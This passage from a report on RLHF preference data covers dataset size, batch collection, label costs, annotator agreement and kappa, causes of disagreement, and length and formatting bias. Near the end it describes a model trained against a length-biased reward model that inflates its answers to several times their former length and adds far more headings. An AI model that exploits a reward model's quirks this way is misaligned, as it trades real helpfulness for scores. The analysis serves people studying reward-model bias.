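A plain logarithm fits almost as well and gives similar shares, such as 71% at 50,000 pairs. The curve also kept its shape when Aouad and colleagues simulated human inconsistency, which changed about a third of the labels. If human data behave the same way, the first 50,000 pairs contribute about three times as much as the next 250,000 combined.

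This result may well not carry over to human preference datasets. The 300,000 comparisons covered only 1,000 prompts, with 300 pairs for each, while HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 prompts with one pair each. A reward model probably learns more from a new prompt than from another pair for an old one. The researchers also selected from existing responses instead of training a language model, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

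A small experiment with human labels also shows diminishing returns. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a 125-million-parameter model on different fractions of a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Average accuracy rose from 60.4% with a tenth of the data to 64.8% with three tenths and 65.6% with four tenths, then fell to 64.9% with half. The leveling-off may be due as much to the model's small size as to the data.

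### Choosing better pairs

A team that cannot afford more preference pairs can try to collect more useful ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) compared four public datasets by training reward models on samples of different sizes. More data generally improved accuracy on test pairs from the same dataset. The gains were largest for SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, where each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7%, depending on the model.

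On RewardBench, which uses comparisons from other sources, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. As few as 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF, although HH-RLHF led on reasoning. These results suggest that builders should decide what they want the model to learn before deciding how many pairs to buy.

Shen and colleagues also tried selecting pairs whose two responses differed more in content, without changing the number of pairs. This often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters but made little difference to models with a billion or more. Filtering by agreement worked better at NVIDIA, where leaving out disputed pairs raised a large reward model's RewardBench score by about a point.

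Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every response is secular, collecting more labels cannot reveal this difference in preferences.

When researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one reflected traditional values in only 15% of cases, averaged across 21 models. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. The researchers then fine-tuned models on the prompts from PRISM, with an AI judge choosing responses that fit a particular set of values. Models trained on the original responses did little better than chance at expressing those values, while those trained on the deliberately varied responses beat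 the model before fine-tuning about 70% to 90% of the time.

The AI judge both labeled the training data and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't measure the quality of human labels. But the varied responses came from one model and the original ones from 21, so adding more models is not a reliable way to add variety. The researchers used the new method to build Community Alignment.

### Why large projects collect in batches

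Developers train a reward model on pairs of responses that annotators have compared. They then train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, and it soon writes responses unlike those in the data. The reward model's scores are less reliable for these new responses. Developers can correct them by collecting preferences on fresh pairs from the improved model and retraining the reward model, and they can repeat the cycle.

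Bai and colleagues collected their helpfulness data in three stages. Annotators first compared responses from an early model, then responses that a reward model had picked from several candidates (usually 16), and finally responses from models trained with RLHF, which the researchers updated about once a week for five weeks. The final reward model predicted 74% of the annotators' choices correctly in the first stage, 70% in the second and 67% in the third. As the responses improved, it became harder to tell which of two was better.

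To test whether the newer data were more useful, the researchers trained two chatbots on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only data from the first stage, and the other used about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. Annotators clearly preferred the second chatbot. This is good evidence for mixing in newer comparisons, but some of the gain may have come from better labels, because the researchers suspected that their annotators had improved over the project.

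Meta's researchers worked on a larger scale. They collected 14 weekly batches for Llama 2, and the last was 45 times the size of the first:

| Batch | Pairs in the batch | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 |
| 3 | 30,146 | 52,779 |
| 6 | 57,746 | 196,106 |
| 9 | 127,235 | 502,964 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 |

More than half of the pairs arrived in the last four batches. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more annotators and to annotators working faster with experience. The schedule also helped because most of the money was spent on responses from the later, better versions of the model. The team writes that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on a new version's responses, so they gathered new preferences with the latest version before each round of training.

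Annotators wrote the prompts, and the researchers asked them for simple ones at first and harder ones later. The average example, meaning the conversation so far and one response, grew from 547 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,008. Annotators also increasingly said that one response was only negligibly better or that they were unsure. Later pairs therefore took longer to read and usually differed less in quality.

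Old pairs still have some value. The Llama 2 team began with public datasets while waiting for its own labels, then kept them in the mixture because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. But public pairs are off-policy from the start for a developer who downloads them. Lambert cites research in which pairs from the developer's own family of models worked better for RLHF than popular datasets with responses from many models.

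### A six-week contract

The need for fresh responses makes human preference data awkward to buy. Lambert describes a fairly small data vendor contract, worth about $500,000. After the buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions, the vendor delivers labels every week for six weeks. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer should expect to throw out a larger share of them. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

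That leaves little time to fix problems. If the buyer can't train on each batch as it arrives, the vendor gets no useful feedback and annotators keep comparing responses from an outdated model. A team new to RLHF may reach the last weeks of collection without a better model and still have to continue. Postponing is also difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code.

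Vendors tend to favor customers with large budgets or famous names, so small buyers are in a weaker position. Lambert writes that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after a customer threatened legal or financial action. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data they never used in a final model. These are one practitioner's observations. He expects buying to become more efficient as AI feedback takes over more of the work.

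### Estimating the cost of a label

Most papers report the number of labels but not their price, and Lambert gives a price but no label count. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report both the number of choices and the pay, which was $28 to $90 an hour depending on the annotator's country and education. They don't report the time per choice, so the pay per choice can't be calculated.

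Stiennon and colleagues write that OpenAI's training set of summary comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means 5,000 hours, each of the 64,832 comparisons took about 4.6 minutes. This is only a rough guide to Community Alignment, whose annotators read four responses instead of two, wrote most of their own prompts and explained 44% of their choices, but didn't have to read a long post first. The table shows the wages for one choice at several annotation speeds.

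| Minutes per choice | At $28 an hour | At $90 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.40 | $4.50 |
| 5 | $2.33 | $7.50 |
| 10 | $4.67 | $15.00 |

At five minutes, wages for the whole dataset would range from $540,000 at the lowest pay rate to $1.75 million at the highest. If that time is right, the actual total should fall between the two, because pay rates varied.

A vendor also has to recruit, train and check its annotators, and make a profit. Suppose it charges twice what it pays them, an assumed rate rather than a documented one. A label that takes five minutes then costs the buyer $4.67 to $15, and the $500,000 contract buys 33,000 to 107,000 labels, or 11,000 to 36,000 pairs with three labels each. This may help explain why datasets with repeated labels tend to be small. If the buyer throws out a quarter of the labels, each remaining one costs a third more.

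Anthropic paid workers by the task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. These workers produced about 80% of its data and worked much faster than those on the freelancing site Upwork. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage very good conversations on platforms like Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. They had to raise the pay per task when workers pointed out that the second-stage models replied more slowly, so a slow model can make labels more expensive.

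At $4.67 to $15 a label, doubling a dataset the size of OpenAI's summarization dataset would cost about $300,000 to $970,000, and doubling it again would cost twice as much. In OpenAI's experiment, doubling the data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.1%. Doubling the size of the reward model raised accuracy more and required no new labels.

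## Repeat-labelling studies: how far annotators agree

In most published studies where several people labeled the same pairs, two annotators chose the same response roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time. Knowing how reliable the existing labels are helps a builder decide whether to pay for twice as many.

### Agreement rates since 2020

Four of the newer figures below come from three benchmarks: *HREF* (2024) for following instructions, *RMB* (2024) for reward models, and *DramaGrow* (2026) for AI judges of drama series. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), Yan, Lou and colleagues compared two groups of annotators for the Chinese company Baichuan. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people redid their own choices after three days.

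| Labels | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Two annotators | 72% |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | 73% |
| OpenAI's summaries, 2020 | An annotator and a researcher | 73% to 77%, depending on the sample |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two screened annotators | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | A crowdworker and a researcher | About 63% |
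| *HREF* | Each annotator and the other three | 67% |
| *RMB* | Student annotators judging helpfulness | 70% |
| *RMB* | Student annotators judging harmlessness | 86% |
| Baichuan, 2024 | A trained group and an outside group, with ties allowed | 70% |
| *DramaGrow* | Two of five annotators, with ties allowed | 76% to 78% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person three days apart, with ties allowed | 68% |

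The OpenAI researchers who wrote the summarization instructions agreed with each other no more often than their annotators did. Agreement depended more on how difficult the comparison was. Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same preference-trained model, and about 80% when a person had written one of them. After discussing a comparison, they agreed about 95% of the time, presumably in part because they noticed things a colleague had seen and in part because they persuaded each other.

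Screening annotators did not produce unusually high agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired screened and unscreened annotators from the same vendors, and the unscreened ones agreed with each other more often, by a gap well outside the margins of error. The two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty, so this doesn't show that screening lowers agreement. The 16 people who labeled pairs for *HREF* had degrees and had judged at least 9 of 10 easy pairs correctly, but their agreement ranged from about 60% to 74% across 11 kinds of task.

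The lowest figure in the table is from Bai and colleagues, who let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. It measures how often crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers, not with each other.

Annotators do not always agree with their own earlier labels. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged comparisons twice and preferred the same response both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. They were less consistent when their first answer was "slightly better", and the researchers later tested models only on the pairs labeled "much better".

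Suppose each person has a usual preference but departs from it at random 20% of the time. They will repeat their own earlier choice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Two people with identical preferences will agree with each other equally often. If most annotators are this inconsistent, that alone could produce agreement rates near 70%. The estimate is based on 75 comparisons, so its margin of error is about 11 points either way. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats inconsistency as a sign that an annotator may have no real preference.

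### When the measures differ

The number of options affects these rates. The 38% agreement between annotators and researchers in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* understates how closely they agreed, because they chose among four summaries, not two.

*DramaGrow* had five annotators label each of 96 pairs and let them answer "hard to distinguish". All five agreed on 54 pairs, four agreed on 20, three agreed on 21, and one pair split two, two and one. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, of 0.558. The 76% to 78% in the table is how often any two of the five agreed. It is a range because when only three agreed, the other two may or may not have agreed with each other.

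Kappa can also be 0 when annotators agree almost perfectly. For *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly constructed. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs. Kappa was 0 because the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator accepted, was also 99.5%. With only one rejection, the check could not show whether the annotators would recognize the same bad pairs.

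A milder form of this problem probably affected NVIDIA's ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports a final weighted kappa of 0.79 for helpfulness but 0.43 for coherence. Nearly all the responses were coherent, with an average score of 3.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, so there were few large differences for annotators to agree on.

### Why NVIDIA's kappas are so high

NVIDIA reports a weighted kappa of 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference and 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which would normally indicate very strong agreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, report only 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Three NVIDIA researchers worked on both HelpSteer2-Preference and *Diverging Preferences*, and the figures are compatible because they describe different labels:

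| Labels on HelpSteer2 responses | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Differences between helpfulness ratings, unfiltered | 0.389 |
| Direct preferences, unfiltered | 0.489 |
| Direct preferences, using the closest three labels and leaving out widely disputed pairs | 0.843 |
| The same, also leaving out ties | 0.878 |

Filtering accounts for about four fifths of the gap between the first and last rows. The rest may come from asking for a direct choice instead of subtracting one rating from another, since each rating has its own error.

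A small invented set shows how filtering has this effect. Four annotators label six pairs on NVIDIA's scale, where negative numbers favor Response 1:

| Pair | All labels | Labels kept for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3, −3, −2, 1 | −3, −3, −2 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 3 | −2, −2, −2, −1 | −2, −2, −2 |
| 4 | −1, −1, 1, 2 | None, because the closest three average to a tie |
| 5 | −3, −1, 2, 3 | None, because even the closest three are far apart |
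| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 3, 3 |

NVIDIA's version of weighted kappa penalizes the square of each difference. For several annotators, it can be written as

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between two people's labels for the same pair) / (average squared difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole set)

| Labels counted | Number of labels | Difference within a pair | Difference at random | Weighted kappa |
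|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24 | 4.94 | 9.04 | 0.45 |
| Closest three for each pair | 18 | 2.11 | 9.39 | 0.78 |
| The same, without pair 5 | 15 | 0.80 | 9.46 | 0.92 |
| The same, without pairs 4 and 5 | 12 | 0.33 | 11.33 | 0.97 |

Two annotators initially favor the same response 69% of the time, which is an ordinary rate. After half of the labels are removed, with none changed, they agree every time.

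NVIDIA's rules would produce a high kappa even from random labels. If three people graded every pair by rolling a die marked with the six grades, all three would favor the same response in a quarter of the pairs. The rules would keep exactly those pairs for training, and the weighted kappa for those pairs would be 0.86.

NVIDIA's annotators had an unfiltered kappa of 0.489, which measures how far they agreed about the responses. Guessing would have given a kappa of about 0, so they were clearly not guessing. The filtered kappa alone couldn't have shown this, because it measures how uniform the training labels are.

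The kappas for HelpSteer3-Preference were also calculated after filtering. They are 0.857 for the multilingual part and just under 0.90 for the general, science and code parts. Wang and colleagues credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, but without an unfiltered kappa we cannot tell how much recruitment and quality control contributed. The analysis also appears to include ties, so the most comparable figure for the older dataset is 0.843, not 0.878.

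### Whether rubrics and training raise agreement

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) gives unusually clear figures from before and after a change to its annotation instructions. Annotators judged AI answers to questions about images. In pilot rounds, some objected to details that could not be determined from the image, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers rewrote the instructions to focus on major errors and major omissions, and explained what counted as each.

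The share of cases in which all three annotators agreed on whether a response was correct rose from 61% to 75%. Agreement between pairs of annotators was higher, rising from 74% to 83%, because when three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees. For choosing the better response, what the researchers call "non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%.

The new instructions probably helped raise agreement, but annotators may also have improved with practice, and the later rounds may have had easier items or different people. The instructions also changed the task, because annotators no longer reported small or doubtful errors. This gave them fewer chances to disagree, even if they were no better at finding serious errors.

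Agreement rose more in *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, climbing over two months from between 60% and 70% to between 88% and 92%. Researchers and annotators had disagreed about how an assistant should discuss subjects such as gun control, and whether an incorrect answer could count as harmless. The researchers decided that their criteria for harm were too simple, and replacing them raised agreement in quality checks by about 15%. However, the teams discussed annotators' questions almost daily during part of the project, and the researchers accepted only batches that reached 90% agreement, so the final figures partly reflect the vendor learning to meet its target.

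Annotators' agreement on helpfulness ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 rose from a weighted kappa of 0.465 to 0.706, and then to 0.791 after a final filter. Wang and colleagues had clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to rate a response when the prompt is unclear. But they had also kept only the three closest ratings, removed annotators who often disagreed with others, and had people review every annotation at least twice. They eventually excluded about half of all annotations. The clearer guidelines may therefore explain only a small part of the increase.

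To study annotator training, Baichuan compared an expert group of highly educated employees, who had been through several rounds of annotation training, with an outside group from the general public. Both groups labeled the same 209 items, choosing one response or a tie for each. Yan and colleagues found that the groups agreed on 70% of the items and chose opposite winners on 4.5%, or about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

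When only win or lose labels are counted, the groups matched 77% of the time and chose opposite winners 6.5% of the time. So when both groups named a winner, they named the same one about 92% of the time. Most disagreements between experts and outsiders were about whether there was a difference worth reporting, rather than which response was better.

That doesn't show whether training makes annotators more consistent. Baichuan would need to compare agreement within each group, and even then the effect of training would be hard to separate from that of education, because the experts differed from the outsiders in both.

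None of these projects randomly assigned annotators to different rubrics, and published experiments that do so are hard to find. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 70% to 75% would need two groups of about 1,250 pairs each, with two labels per pair, or 5,000 labels in total. At the earlier estimate of $4.67 to $15 a label, that would cost about $23,000 to $75,000.

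### What annotators disagree about

A rubric can only help with disagreements that its writers anticipate. Zhang and colleagues read disputed pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 to find out why annotators disagreed. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one saw more than a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed.

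The researchers developed a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 disputed pairs in each dataset. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each. Many pairs had several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Told to act as a database server, one response describes itself and the other waits for a command | 20% | 22% |
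| Length | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A plain list or a set of headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | Rejecting physical punishment for pets or listing "acceptable" kinds | 16% | 0% |
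| Refusal for lack of ability | Declining to solve a garbled sum or attempting it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusing or complying | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two ways of refusing | Two different corrections of a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Wrong facts, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

HelpSteer2 has almost no disputes about refusals, perhaps because its annotators had instructions to flag unsafe content. Length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. An average preference for long responses, a common worry among people who train chatbots, can hide the fact that some annotators prefer short ones.

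Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it counts errors in the responses, and an annotator can also misread a response that has none. The researchers also examined only disputed pairs. Many pairs that annotators agree on also differ in length, so a difference in length does not show that length caused the dispute. Asking the annotators would have been a better test. The researchers agreed moderately with one another on the full list of causes for each pair, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

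Different causes of disagreement suggest different remedies. Annotators with relevant expertise should miss fewer errors, and the person who wrote an unclear request can explain what it meant. If a rubric had everyone prefer the shorter response, it could settle disputes about length, but agreement would rise only because annotators had stopped recording their own preferences.

### Disagreement as noise or as real difference

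Dataset builders who treat disagreement as noise take a majority vote or remove disputed pairs. OpenAI's results give this view some support. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority label of three annotators, agreement with researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Voting would not have this effect if annotators had firm differences in taste and were evenly split. NVIDIA's RewardBench score rose by about a point after it removed disputed pairs, which also fits this view.

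Researchers who want to keep disagreement in the data see it as information about what different people want. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 people to judge each pair of responses to open-ended prompts, which have many good answers. The votes were often widely split. Reward models and AI judges matched human ratings less well on responses that divided annotators, even when overall quality was similar.

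A split vote or an agreement rate alone can't show whether annotators' preferences really differ. The best way to find out is to have many people judge the same pairs twice. If the same people take the same sides both times, the difference is real.

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how disagreement between annotators affects reward models. They used OpenAI's summary comparisons, some of which many people had labelled. In one comparison, all 22 annotators preferred the same summary, and in another, annotators split 11 to 11. Gooding and Mansoor trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mixture of agreement levels, and a random sample.

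The mixed set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. The researchers also compared each model's scores with expert ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the scores and ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
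| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Mixed agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that people agree most when one summary is obviously worse, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn superficial signs of quality. That fits the results for coherence and relevance, but the mixed set did much worse than the high-agreement set on factual consistency. The main accuracy test also used a random sample of comparisons, which favoured models trained on a similar mixture. For a builder, the most encouraging result may be that training on a random sample worked well for all four qualities without any selection.

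Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still worth including. NVIDIA may have found the opposite because it used RewardBench, a benchmark with one accepted answer for every item.

A reward model can fail to reflect disagreement between annotators even when disputed pairs are kept in its training data. In theory, if annotators split evenly over two responses, the model should give them nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2 ratings combined by majority vote, and found that the scores of the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner. The gap was still 1.34 points when annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when they mostly agreed on a tie.

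Training on every individual label instead of a combined one did not solve the problem. The researchers tested whether the size of the gap between two responses' scores could identify strongly divided pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. A model that predicted a range of scores for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, but it would still miss many divided pairs. It predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary models did.

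## Experiments and audits: what sways a choice besides quality

Two annotators may choose the same response because it is better, or because it is longer and they both like long answers. Their agreement rate is the same either way. To find out what influences these choices, researchers have studied annotators while they work and searched finished datasets for features that chosen responses share.

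### How annotators read two responses

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how people read before they choose. All the text on the screen was blurred, and people had to move the mouse over words to read them, so the mouse's movements showed roughly what they read, in what order and for how long. The researchers recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and had three of them judge each of 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

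People re-read something in 54% of trials. They went back to the response they chose in 38% of trials, to the rejected response in 25% and to the prompt in 26%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last. The researchers interpret this as a final check. It could also mean that people had already decided and wanted confirmation, since a thorough check would include another look at the response they were about to reject.

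People also tended to stop reading early, skipping more words near the ends of responses than at the beginning. They skipped more in rejected responses (about 22 words on average) than in chosen ones (about 16). This habit makes a mistake in the last sentence easier to miss than one in the first, though it makes sense to stop reading a response that is clearly worse. In the invented record about the Moon, the wrong number is in the last few words of the chosen response.

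Reading patterns were somewhat related to agreement. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the two responses and read about 7% more slowly. Going back and forth is also a kind of re-reading, but the results are compatible if one more look helps people decide and several more looks mean that the choice is close. Both groups read about the same proportion of the words (58% for those who agreed and 57% for those who disagreed).

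These are correlations, so they don't show that telling annotators to re-read would improve their labels. Careful people may both re-read more and agree more. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response, but they did not test this.

An annotator can pay close attention and still choose poorly. In one pair, the user wanted flavorings to mix into beef patties. The annotator lingered on a claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon, then chose the response containing it over one that suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix.

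The researchers placed each response on the left or right at random, and people showed no detectable preference for either position. With almost 3,000 choices, a bias stronger than about 53 to 47 would probably have shown up. But the responses averaged fewer than 150 words, so position could still matter for long answers, which are harder to keep in mind.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. In the experiment, annotators marked errors in answers that language models had written with varying assertiveness and complexity. A rubric that puts accuracy first doesn't solve this problem, because annotators can't penalize errors they don't notice. Letting annotators check facts on the web, as NVIDIA did, should help more, but NVIDIA didn't measure the effect.

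### Answers without a preference behind them

Annotators have to answer even when they don't care which response is better. Survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to annotation and distinguishes four kinds of answer. Its examples come from PRISM, where some people rated the same response to the same prompt more than once.

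| Kind of answer | What it means | Example, with one person's ratings out of 100 | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but has to answer | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
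| Measurement artifact | The person misread the response or misunderstood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good: 63 and 85 | 1 |

The 44 cases in the table are all repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also somewhat circular. The researchers decided that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, then reported that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude. The person who gave the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have used the scale differently each time.

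It is unclear how common such inconsistency is. The main text reports that when the same person rated two near-identical items in PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). In an appendix, the figure is 55% of about 44,000 pairs at the same similarity threshold. The larger set may include different responses to the same prompt, which people ought to rate differently.

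Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests:

- **Time:** ask the same question again later. A different answer suggests that the person has no preference.
- **Wording:** rephrase the question without changing its meaning. A different answer suggests a preference constructed on the spot.
- **Order:** swap the two responses. A different answer suggests that the person is taking shortcuts.
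- **Related items:** ask several questions that involve the same value. Contradictory answers suggest that the person has no settled position on it.

Consistency tests, including these four, cannot detect a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "kind" when the researchers meant "informative".

The researchers tried the wording test on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. It contained three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged to be equivalent. In 17% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's control systems and 0 to a reworded version. Another pair was less closely matched. One prompt asked how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asked for detailed steps,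 so some people could reasonably rate the two differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. They split the annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew panels of five from each. According to the appendix, panels from the more consistent half reversed the full group's verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 reversals would be only 11%. Together the counts make 28, or almost 19%, so the published figure may include verdicts that changed when the researchers removed the consistent annotators. A random half of the annotators would presumably reverse some close verdicts too, and the comparison doesn't show how many.

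The definition of inconsistency is a bigger problem. The researchers compared how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random prompts. Someone who rates everything about privacy as very harmful would therefore seem more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones. This may partly explain why the "consistent" half gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average.

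These findings apply only partly to pairwise choices. PRISM's repeated items are ratings of single responses, and PluriHarms has ratings of prompts without responses. A person whose ratings are all 20 points lower on Tuesday than on Monday would fail the time test, but would still choose the same response on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The problem is more likely to affect close calls and questions about values. Still, the ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their own pairwise choices only 68% of the time.

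Builders could measure this in their own data at little cost. The researchers recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which is too few to compare individuals. If a person's true consistency is 68%, an estimate from 20 items has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. An estimate for the whole team would be much more precise.

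Age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so builders can't use them to screen out inconsistent annotators when they hire. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model.

### Length and formatting

In every part of HelpSteer3-Preference, chosen responses are longer than rejected ones and have more formatting. Wang and colleagues report these differences in the average response:

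| Part of the dataset | Length | Headings | Bold text | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | +9% | +193% | +52% | +14% |
| Science | +11% | +120% | +43% | +18% |
| Code | +19% | +120% | +65% | +32% |
| Multilingual | +4% | +263% | +77% | +7% |

The figures for headings are so large because headings are rare. In the general part, there is about one heading for every 8 chosen responses and one for every 24 rejected ones.

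NVIDIA's rubric, which counts length only when two responses are otherwise tied, did not eliminate the difference in length between preferred and rejected responses. The difference might have been larger without that rule, but nobody labeled the same pairs without it. Longer responses may also have won because they were more complete, and the rubric rewards completeness.

Formatting is different because the rubric tells annotators to favor responses that are easier to read thanks to paragraphs, lists or tables. At least some of the extra formatting in chosen responses is therefore there because annotators followed instructions, and a builder who doesn't want it should change the rubric first.

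The small differences in the table had large effects on reward models. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the three English parts and another on the multilingual part, then tested both on RM-Bench, which pairs correct responses with incorrect ones in different styles. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct response.

| Correct response | Incorrect response | English model | Multilingual model |
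|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Concise | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Concise | Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Concise | Long and formatted | 54.9% | 76.7% |
| Long | Long | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Long | Long and formatted | 75.8% | 79.8% |

When both responses have the same style, the models are about equally accurate. Length is much more likely to mislead the English model than the multilingual one.

Reinforcement learning against these reward models exaggerated the difference. English annotators had chosen responses that were 9% to 19% longer than the ones they rejected, but training with the English reward model made the average answer on three chatbot benchmarks 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before. With the multilingual reward model, average length changed by less than 5%. On WildBench, a benchmark based on real user requests, the number of headings per answer rose from 0.6 to 9.7 with the English reward model,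 but only to 1.0 with the multilingual one.

One test prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. Before training with the English reward model, the model wrote a tune and explained it in a few short paragraphs. Afterwards, it began with a guide to the notation, then wrote the tune, explained it line by line, recommended software and gave tips for composing more. Wang and colleagues think a beginner might welcome all this, and that many annotators for the general part may have been beginners in the topics they judged.

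The longer answers also scored higher on Arena Hard. The original model scored 62.4, compared with 87.0 for the version trained with the English reward model and 69.8 for the one trained with the multilingual reward model. But these scores come from an AI judge that may itself favor long answers, so they don't show how much the answers improved.

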